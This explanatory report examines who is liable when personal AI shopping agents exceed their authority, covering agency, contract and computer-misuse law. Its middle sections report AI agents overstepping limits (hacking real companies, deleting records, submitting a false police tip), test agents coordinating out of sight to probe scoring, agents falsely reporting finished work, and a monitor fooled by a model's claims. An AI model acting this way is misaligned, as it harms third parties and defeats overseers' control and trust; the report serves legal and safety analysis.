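# Who answers for harm when a personal AI agent exceeds its authority

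## What a personal AI agent is, and whose permission it needs

A personal AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out tasks for one person, such as buying groceries, booking an appointment or writing to a landlord. It works mostly on other people's websites. The user names the result she wants and leaves the steps to the software, so it sometimes takes a step that she never asked for or that the website's owner forbids. It may pay too much, open an account under a false name, or get past a check meant to keep automated visitors out. Such steps are called impermissible means, which are ways of reaching the user's goal that the law, the website's rules or the user's own instructions forbid.

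When a personal AI agent exceeds its authority, who pays or faces punishment depends on a mix of agency doctrine (the rules on acting through someone else), computer misuse law, statutes against ticket scalping, negligence, product liability and contract law. Most of these rules are older than the software. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz calls the question of responsibility unsettled in the United States and does not expect one answer to fit every case.

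This report refers to three parties. The user gives the agent its task and access to her accounts or payment details. The developer is the company that makes and runs the agent. The platform is the website or online service where the agent acts, such as a shop or a ticket seller.

An agent's "developer" may be two companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025 and found that most ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A firm that sells a shopping agent therefore often writes the instructions and tools for a model that another company trained. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper on agency law, divides control further, among the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that builds a product around it, and the user who types the request, any of whom can cause the agent to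 act wrongly.

### From request to click

*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a study by Britain's consumer and competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, lists what an AI agent may do once it has a goal: break the goal into subtasks, plan their order, fetch live data from other services, make payments, and store a memory of past interactions. The regulator also found that most agents then available to consumers were narrow and cautious, and usually asked the user before acting.

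Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, distinguish agents from chatbots by their ability to carry out a plan, whereas a chatbot's travel plan has no effect until a person acts on it. The AI model at the centre of an agent produces only text, so ordinary program code around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of such systems, describes how the harness turns a web page into text and attaches an identifier to each element. The model replies with an action and an identifier, such as an instruction to click element 1582, and the harness performs the click. Other agents work from an image of the page, and the model supplies screen coordinates instead. When the page changes, the harness passes the new version to the model, and the cycle repeats.

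A purchase limit printed beside the price therefore reaches the model as text, just as the price does. A limit three links away in the terms and conditions may never reach it.

Many errands also need an account. When a user signs in to an online shop, the shop's server sends her browser a cookie, a string of characters that identifies her. The browser returns the cookie on later visits so she doesn't have to sign in again. An agent using that browser can therefore act under her name without knowing her password.

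Developers differ in how often their agents ask the user for approval. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT will ask for confirmation before a booking or a payment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, the product page for a browser extension, says the user must approve purchases and anything irreversible, but it also warns that the model's errors can lead to actions she did not intend. Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant, had no such approval steps when Staufer and colleagues examined its documentation. Even when an agent does ask, the user approves only the goods and the price, and may not learn how the agent got to the checkout.

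### In the user's browser or on the developer's servers

Comet is also the best documented example of an agent that runs in the user's browser, because Amazon sued its developer, Perplexity, over it in November 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity that describes Comet's three parts: an ordinary web browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser that automates some of the browsing, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. According to the brief, the AI systems receive the user's request and some information about the page and work out the next action, but only the browser contacts the shop. The user's password and cookies stay on her device. Amazon objected that Comet passes at least some of what it collects on Amazon's pages to Perplexity's servers.

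OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and uses its own cookies and signed-in sessions instead of those on the user's device. The user signs in through a secure form and stays signed in until the session expires. The agent keeps working after she closes her laptop. Websites therefore receive traffic from a machine that OpenAI runs. OpenAI acknowledges that each website decides whether to admit the agent, and that a site that works normally in the user's own browser may turn it away.

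One company may offer both designs. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser on the user's own machine, as well as an extension that uses the session already open in her Chrome browser. ChatGPT selects the cloud browser when a task calls for it, without the user having to choose it, so she may not be sure whose computer her task started from. A federal appeals court rested its August 2026 ruling in Amazon's case on whose computer that was.

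The platform may not know that an agent is visiting. Of the 30 products in the index, seven published stable details that a website could use to recognize them. Six used the browser signature of ordinary Chrome and home or local internet addresses, so their visits resembled a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests, which let a website check them against a public key.

### Software cannot be the defendant

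A legal person is anyone, human or corporate, who can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Software is not a legal person, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects American courts to keep treating it that way. The firm points out that software cannot pay a fine or appear in court. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have put this rule into statute. The appeals court in Amazon's case called Perplexity's assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The starting point is the same in English law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026.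 According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, its reasoning begins with the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.

The older rules assumed that an agent could be sued, but an AI agent cannot be. Riedl and Desai give the example of a human agent whose principal (the person on whose behalf and under whose control an agent acts) tells him to spend up to $100 on sending a document. If he spends $150, he owes her the extra $50, and knowing this beforehand keeps him careful. An AI agent has no such liability to keep it careful, and if it overspends, the user bears the extra $50 unless she can recover it from the developer or the seller.

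Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute does not divide liability between developers and users.

### Authority from the user, authorization from the platform

An agent on somebody else's website needs two permissions, from two different people, and everyday words such as "allowed" blur them.

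Authority is the power that the user has given the agent to act for her. Some of it is express, given through her instructions, her settings and the boxes she ticked. The rest is implied, because nobody can spell out every step. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, extends a human agent's authority to what he reasonably understands the task to require. Suppose the principal in the mailing example also wants the document to arrive by 10 a.m., and her human agent finds one carrier at $95 and another at $75. Riedl and Desai think he may reasonably choose the more expensive one if the cheaper one has been unreliable, even though she never mentioned carriers. How far this reasoning applies to software is debatable, because the *Restatement* also requires the agent's consent, and software cannot consent.

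Authorization is permission to enter a computer system, and it usually comes from the system's owner. A user who gives her agent authority to act for her does not thereby give it permission to enter someone else's website. Nor does a platform's decision to admit agents show that the user wanted to buy anything.

The two permissions can come together or apart, which makes four cases:

- The agent has both. A user asks for a restaurant table, the booking site admits her developer's agent, and she confirms the reservation before the agent makes it.
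- The agent has authority without authorization. Amazon put Comet here. It had told Perplexity before the launch, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts, that the company's AI products had no authorization to use its store, and Amazon customers sent Comet there anyway. The trial court agreed that Comet entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The appeals court later set the trial court's order aside on the ground that Perplexity was not the one entering.
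- The agent has authorization without authority. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that went beyond its user's wishes and bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, taxes and fees included. The shop's permission was never the difficulty. The order went through, and the customer had not wanted it.
- The agent has neither. A user asks only for a comparison of prices. The agent gets past a shop's block on automated visitors and places an order as well.

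Some website rules limit what visitors may do on the site, not whether they may access it. For example, a site may limit each customer to four tickets, and breaking that limit is not obviously the same as accessing the site without permission.

### What can follow, and whose state of mind counts

The mildest legal consequence is that the user is bound by a contract and owes the price of what the agent bought. Nobody has to be at fault for this. A court looks at whether she authorized the purchase, or whether the seller could reasonably believe from her conduct that she had. Wishes she kept to herself count for little. Liability for breach generally doesn't require fault either, so a customer who breaks a term she has accepted is liable even if she broke it by mistake.

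Damages compensate someone for a loss. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that where no contract allocates the risk, the claim is often in negligence, and the injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm. Carelessness is enough to breach the duty. Product liability focuses on the product instead, and in a claim of defective design a court will probably consider whether a safer design was feasible. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee, even if the person who pays was not at fault.

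A civil penalty is paid to the state, and a business can owe one without a criminal conviction. Under British consumer law, for example, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its annual global turnover, a power that Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) stresses to firms deploying agents. Some statutes require proof only of the forbidden act, while others also require proof that the defendant knew or should have known a particular fact.

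Criminal punishment, a fine or prison, generally requires the prosecution to prove a guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt, which means intention, knowledge or at least recklessness. Some statutes carry both criminal and civil sanctions. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against computer intrusion, under which a private company can also sue. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists first, among the things the company must show, that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer.

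Laws that depend on what a person "knows" or "intends" are hard to apply to agents. The law firm Shumaker observes that such a statute may force a court to decide whose conduct and whose intent are behind the software's act. The user intended the errand and the developer intended to sell a capable product, but quite possibly no one intended the particular step that broke the rule.

### Six tickets

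A single purchase can involve most of these difficulties. A user asks her agent to buy six concert tickets at $150 each. She does not know that the seller has posted a limit of four per customer. The agent opens a second account under an invented name, gets past the seller's test for blocking automated buyers, and buys all six.

The example is invented, but Staufer and colleagues note that a real agent, from Browser Use, was marketed as able to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

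The user clearly authorized the agent to buy six tickets at that price. She didn't mention names or accounts, and it is much harder to say whether asking for six tickets implies permission to invent a customer. The seller allowed her to buy four tickets through her own account, and the limit and the bot check were both meant to prevent what the agent did next. The seller may want to cancel the order, recover a loss or see somebody penalized. The user may want to keep her seats or, if the seller cancels them, get her $900 back.

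In variant A, the agent also exploits a flaw in the seller's site and reads other buyers' data. This harms people who had no dealings with the user or her agent, and it looks much more like the break-ins that computer misuse law targets, even though she asked only for tickets.

In variant B, nothing happens to anyone's data, but the user resells two of the six tickets. The resale is her own deliberate act, whatever she knew about how the agent got them.

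## What agents have done to get round restrictions

A court deciding a negligence claim will ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm and whether it took reasonable care to prevent it. The answers depend partly on what developers already knew about their agents. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of agents that broke into other companies' systems, submitted forms they should not have and accessed data that a website charged for. These incidents happened in evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) or during the developers' internal use, and none began with a task set by a consumer.

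### Ordinary tasks on real websites

The incidents closest to a personal AI agent's work appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). Anthropic sorted them into four groups. Its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and got past limits on their own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact.

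Most of the tasks were mundane. A Korean-language summary on the PyTorchKR forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), lists web searches, scientific analysis, form filling and data collection. Anthropic calls most of the behavior "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". An agent that opened a second account to get round a ticket limit would fit that description.

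On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia Police Department during an Anthropic test. The model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, and one page, on the department's site about unsolved murders, had a tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in or open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything that could do damage, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote as a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of a culprit.

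The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay may matter more than the tip itself for a developer's duty of care, because Anthropic had a full log of the test and still took ten weeks to notice that its model had made a false statement to the police.

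The incident also shows that a list of forbidden acts can miss obvious wrongs, since nobody had thought to include making a false witness statement. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks some of the failures might have been prevented if the instructions had stated the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries more clearly. It also accepts that vague tasks are common in everyday use, and consumers can hardly be expected to write better instructions than an AI company.

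Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. That precaution isn't available for a shopping agent, which has to be online to work.

### Hacking tests that reached real companies

In the largest incident, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

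In one test, agents had to break into software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents stuck on these tasks set up a message board, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it between July 8 and July 13. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. Roughly 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have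 improved the agents' results.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

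OpenAI had some warning, because in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI fixed several weaknesses and resumed testing, but within days the agents had rebuilt the board. The company calls the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

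The agents' own reasoning also contained warnings. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then carried on. It is hard to say whether such text can count as anyone's knowledge under statutes that require knowledge or intent, but a developer's monitoring software could at least look for it.

The test conditions differed from those of consumer use. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and most of the activity came from an internal research model that it did not plan to release. In a separate summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

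In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a setup error had left one open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a real security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

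Anthropic then reran parts of these sessions with different evidence. Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real in its reasoning but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A notice on a shop's website forbidding automated purchases might likewise stop one model and have little effect on another.

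### Personal assistants in a laboratory

In February 2026, for the paper *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents on OpenClaw, free software for setting up a personal AI assistant. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a user in charge of it, an email account, a chat channel, stored memory and control of its own virtual computer. The team placed no restrictions on the agents' tools, and the agents could rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers made requests of the agents and tried to trick or break them.

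The study reports eleven cases in which something went wrong. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their users, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their own systems and used up computing resources without limit. One agent was supposed to protect a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not.

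These failures matter for authority, though they differ from getting past a website's controls. An agent that obeys a stranger uses its user's account to act for someone who has no right to instruct it. If the agent then misreports what it did, the user may not discover the problem in time to undo it.

The researchers were looking for failures, and finding one was enough to make a case study, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. The study also describes five situations in which the feared failure did not occur. For example, agents refused to help forge an email's sender or to alter data directly. They also showed little initiative, usually asking for detailed instructions even when a researcher had told them to act on their own.

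### How often models break a restriction

Measured rates range from most runs of a test to fewer than one model response in 10,000, depending on what the tester counts and how hard the test pushes the model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and Anthropic's hacking safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). For its own September assessment, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. The summary of that assessment gives approximate rates for three models but not the number of runs.

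Routine monitoring produced a much lower figure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found the model getting round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of individual responses. The notes also give rates of destructive action in coding tests in which testers wrote the start of the model's response.

| Model | Setting | Rate |
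|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | UK government hacking exercise, safeguards off | 9 of 43 runs (21%) went outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's simulated exercise with no permitted solution | Severely harmful action in about 80% of runs |
| Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same or similar simulated exercises | Harmful or out-of-scope action in about 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding tests with a prewritten opening | Destructive action in 40–48% |
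| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding tests with a prewritten opening | Destructive action in 18–25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's monitoring | Restriction circumvented in under 0.01% of completions |

The lowest figure, a ceiling of 0.01%, is a rate per response, and the risk per errand is higher because one errand takes many responses. If an errand takes 50 responses and the ceiling applies to each, agents would get round a restriction in up to one errand in 200, or 5,000 in a million. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that agents get round restrictions as often on shopping errands as in the work Anthropic monitored. But a developer with many users can foresee that some agents will get round restrictions, even if any one user would consider it very unlikely.

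Newer models did better in the simulated exercises, and Anthropic has some evidence that training helped. Adding more exercises in good conduct to a model's training reduced what the company calls biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do on a real website.

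Safeguards outside the model can also stop an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that in this case detects attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks an attempt before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested its new live-blocking monitors against its three main hacking incidents, they reliably caught the behavior. The hacking classifiers on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents, and those in the more autonomous mode of products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's statements that the environment was simulated as true.

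Developers could run similar checks on consumer errands, but the checks would cost money and interrupt some tasks. A classifier that recognizes hacking would also probably be little help against a false name on a sign-up form. The form looks the same whether the name is real or invented, so the software would need information about who the user is and what the website allows.

### From tests to consumers' errands

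Anthropic considers the behavior in its hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything and the released products have safeguards. This is plausible for break-ins, and the company's wider search gives it some support. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no further incidents as severe as the four it had reported. There is less reason to be reassured about milder impermissible methods, because the October incidents arose during form filling and data collection.

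OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Tasks with no permitted solution also occur outside laboratories. The user who wants six tickets from a seller that allows four has unknowingly set her agent one. A well-behaved agent would stop and tell her about the limit, but the tests give a developer good reason to expect that some agents won't. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

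This evidence doesn't show how often consumer agents get round restrictions. Many of the tests removed safeguards or set tasks that invited misconduct, and Britain's competition regulator found that most consumer agents were cautious and usually asked before acting. The overpriced eggs that Riedl and Desai describe were a real consumer purchase, but a single case can't establish frequency. Complaints would also be a poor measure. If an agent opens a second account to get tickets and they arrive, the user may never learn how it got them, and the seller may have no way to tell that both accounts serve the same customer.

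## When the user is bound by what the agent did

If the seller in the ticket example discovers the second account, it will probably first try to hold the person whose card paid responsible. She will answer that she never told the software to invent a customer. That answer might succeed if she had sent a human assistant. Agency law generally holds a principal only to acts she authorized, appeared to authorize or later accepted, and to some wrongs her employees commit at work. When the agent is software, a court first has to decide whether these rules apply at all.

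### A tool or an agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees to do so. Kleinberger (2011) gives the textbook rule that a machine or program cannot be an agent, even when it works as a go-between. A comment to section 1.04 of the *Restatement* classifies computer programs as instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the legal consequences are the same as for any other tool. Powell, in an article on autonomous systems, expects truly autonomous software to test this position.

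On this view, what the agent does is the user's own act, so it is no defense that the agent exceeded its authority, just as a shopper who types 60 instead of 6 cannot blame the keyboard. The user might still have other defenses. Contract law sometimes releases a buyer from a mistake that the seller knew about or should have noticed. That could help a user whose agent ordered 600 tickets, but an order for six would not look like a mistake to a seller.

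Alternatively, a court could apply the rules for human agents by analogy, in which case the user might owe nothing for an act outside the agent's authority. A human agent who claims authority he lacks generally has to compensate the person he dealt with. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* points out that an AI agent leaves no independent legal actor to absorb or share the liability. The seller would have to bear the loss or try to recover it from the developer, whom a court might regard as the user's agent or as the software's employer.

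Scholars disagree about how far to apply agency law to AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who tells her agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. He asks whether she has authorized every way of making the money or whether her instruction has unstated limits. He thinks agency law is good at identifying such problems, but its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly to software and instead use it as a list of harms that engineers should design against.

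There is little American case law on this question. Venable wrote in April 2026 that the courts had not yet squarely addressed how agency doctrine applies to AI agents. In August 2026, the appeals court in Amazon's case called Perplexity's assistant a tool, but it was interpreting a computer-intrusion statute, and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns that contract and tort claims remain possible. California's AB 316 also makes it harder for a user to blame the AI's autonomy, though she could reply that her argument is about what she authorized.

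The tool view now has better support, since the *Restatement* expressly adopts it and the main state law on electronic contracts also starts from it. A court may still borrow from the rules on human agents when deciding what a user agreed to.

### What the user asked for

A human agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that she wants him to act as he does. His authority covers the acts she specified and any others "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". H2O's *Agency Law* (2025), an open online casebook, gives the example of a driver who takes a package across the country. He may buy gasoline on the principal's account, but he may not sell her home. An assistant given $5 to fetch a coffee probably has no authority to charge a $12,000 espresso machine to the shop.

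In the ticket example, the user expressly authorized the purchase of six seats at $150 each. Accepting the seller's standard terms is probably incidental to that purchase if the seller won't sell without them. *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009) shows the limit of such authority. A son signed the papers for his mother's admission to a nursing home, including an agreement to arbitrate any dispute. The Nebraska Supreme Court held that he had authority to sign the mandatory paperwork but not the arbitration agreement, because the home did not make it a condition of admission. By the same reasoning, a shopping agent could accept compulsory terms of sale for its user but not an optional insurance policy.

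If the compulsory terms include the four-ticket limit, the user has agreed to that limit through her agent, and buying six tickets breaks her contract.

The seller could argue that the false account was also "necessary", since it would not sell six tickets to one customer. This argument is weak because the *Restatement* test depends on what a reasonable person in the agent's position would think the principal wanted, given everything the agent knew. A human assistant who discovered the limit would realize that the principal didn't know about it when she gave the instruction, and would probably call her before opening a false account.

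Her instructions and past conduct could change the answer. "Get me six, whatever it takes" gives an agent more discretion than "buy six tickets". Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests that a user who has repeatedly let her agent do a type of task without intervening may have given it implied authority to continue. If she noticed a second account the last time she bought tickets and said nothing, she will find it harder to object now.

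The test also assumes that the agent has beliefs. A judge applying it to software would have to ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions, settings and web pages. The agent's log could be important evidence. If it shows that the model read the four-ticket limit and continued without asking, the user could more easily argue that a reasonable agent would have stopped.

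### What the seller could reasonably believe

Sellers rarely see a user's instructions to her agent, so the law also protects their reasonable beliefs. Apparent authority binds a principal when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

Suppose the user had privately told her agent to pay no more than $120 a ticket, and it bought six at $150 through her account, from a seller with no purchase limit. The seller saw only a signed-in customer with a saved card. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* explains that merchants normally treat a signed-in customer's click as authorized because the account, the action and the person are closely linked. Agents weaken that link, but this user gave the software access to her account, and the seller could not have known about her price cap. She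 would probably owe the full $900, $180 over her cap. A human agent would owe her that $180 for exceeding his instructions.

Apparent authority fits the false account badly. The user did nothing to make the seller believe in the invented customer, and the seller did not think it was dealing with her. In agency law she would be an undisclosed principal, someone whose existence the other party doesn't know about. Under the *Restatement*, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what the other party would reasonably have expected, so she might have to pay for the extra tickets. In practice, the seller of tickets to a popular concert would rather cancel and resell them.

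Approval steps reduce the uncertainty. A user who reviews an order and presses "confirm" has agreed to the goods and the price, whatever the software's legal status, but she has not approved a false name that the screen never showed her. Some retailers settle the question in their terms. Target, for example, treats any order that its own AI assistant places as authorized by the customer, according to Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026).

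### Electronic agents in the contract statutes

About 25 years ago, American legislatures dealt with a simpler version of this problem when they acted to make sure that contracts formed by computers were valid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in every state except New York. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or the terms they reached. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract. Other law determines the contract's terms.

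Section 14 therefore defeats one possible argument. A user can't escape a purchase merely because software made it and she never looked at it.

Section 9 of UETA separately addresses whether the purchase was hers. It attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The official comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as her own because they regard the agent as her tool. But the drafters had in mind programs that could act only within preset instructions. They foresaw that later programs might act autonomously, and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

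The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has the same gap, and it is more obvious there. Section 101(h) prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so a court has to return to agency law or to the view that software is a tool.

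Neither statute was written for an agent that pretends to be someone else. In the ticket example, the seller can show that its security procedure linked the first account to the user. For the second account, the same procedure linked the purchase to a person who does not exist, so the seller would need other evidence to connect that purchase to the user, such as the payment card, the delivery address or the agent's log.

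UETA also has a rule on mistakes, but it probably gives the user little help. Under section 10, an individual who makes an error when dealing with another party's electronic agent can sometimes undo the transaction if that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must give prompt notice and not have benefited from what she received. The rule covers a person's own slip at an automated checkout, but a user might argue that her agent's error counts as hers because its other acts do. Even then, most online shops show a review page before payment, and the agent's chance to correct the order would presumably count as hers too.

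Even when a purchase is attributable to the user, it may not be clear which terms she accepted. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* distinguishes authority to buy from assent to particular terms, and a user may have given only the first. On a similar difficulty in English law, Cripps' *Artificial acceptance* (2026) explains that a seller's terms bind an online buyer only if the seller brought them sufficiently to her attention before the contract was formed. Whether a seller meets that requirement when the model reads the page but the user never sees it is uncertain.

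### Two chatbots and their promises

The closest decisions so far concern chatbots that made promises, and in both the defendant was the company behind the chatbot.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt bought the flights, applied in time and was refused a refund.

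In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

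The tribunal decided the case on negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not decide that the chatbot had changed the contract. Commentators nonetheless often treat the case as one about authority. For example, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, in the Syracuse Journal of Science & Technology Law, discusses it under apparent authority.

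The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in January 2026. A chatbot invented a campus for a real university, insisted that the campus existed, and told the user it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. It also suggested that he sue, and he did, asking for nearly 10,000 yuan. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court held that the AI could not make a legally binding statement of intent by itself and that the developer had not authorized it to make one for the company. Neither side appealed. In *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, Liang writes that under the ruling an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's agent or representative.

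Both decisions rest on the premise that software has no legal personality, but one company paid and the other did not, largely because the facts differed. Moffatt relied on a plausible statement about the airline's own fares and spent money because of it. The Chinese user could not show that the false information had affected any later decision, and few people would take a chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan as company policy.

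*Moffatt* is a warning to users that a court may quickly dismiss the idea that their agent is a separate actor. It is a weaker guide to what a user would owe, because Air Canada chose what its chatbot was for and could have corrected it. A consumer chooses her agent and sends it to shop for her, but she can't rewrite the model and may be unable to check what it tells a seller.

### Keeping the tickets

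A principal can accept an unauthorized act after learning of it. This is called ratification, and it gives the act the same effect as if she had authorized it from the start. So a user who never wanted a false account might become responsible for it by keeping the benefit it produced.

A user who accepts what her agent did is generally bound only if she knew what she was accepting. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of all relevant events. But a principal is also bound if she knew of facts that would have led a reasonable person to investigate and went ahead without doing so. In the *Restatement*'s example, a principal accepts her agent's purchase of a chandelier from an old building without inspecting it, and so takes the risk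 that it needs expensive rewiring.

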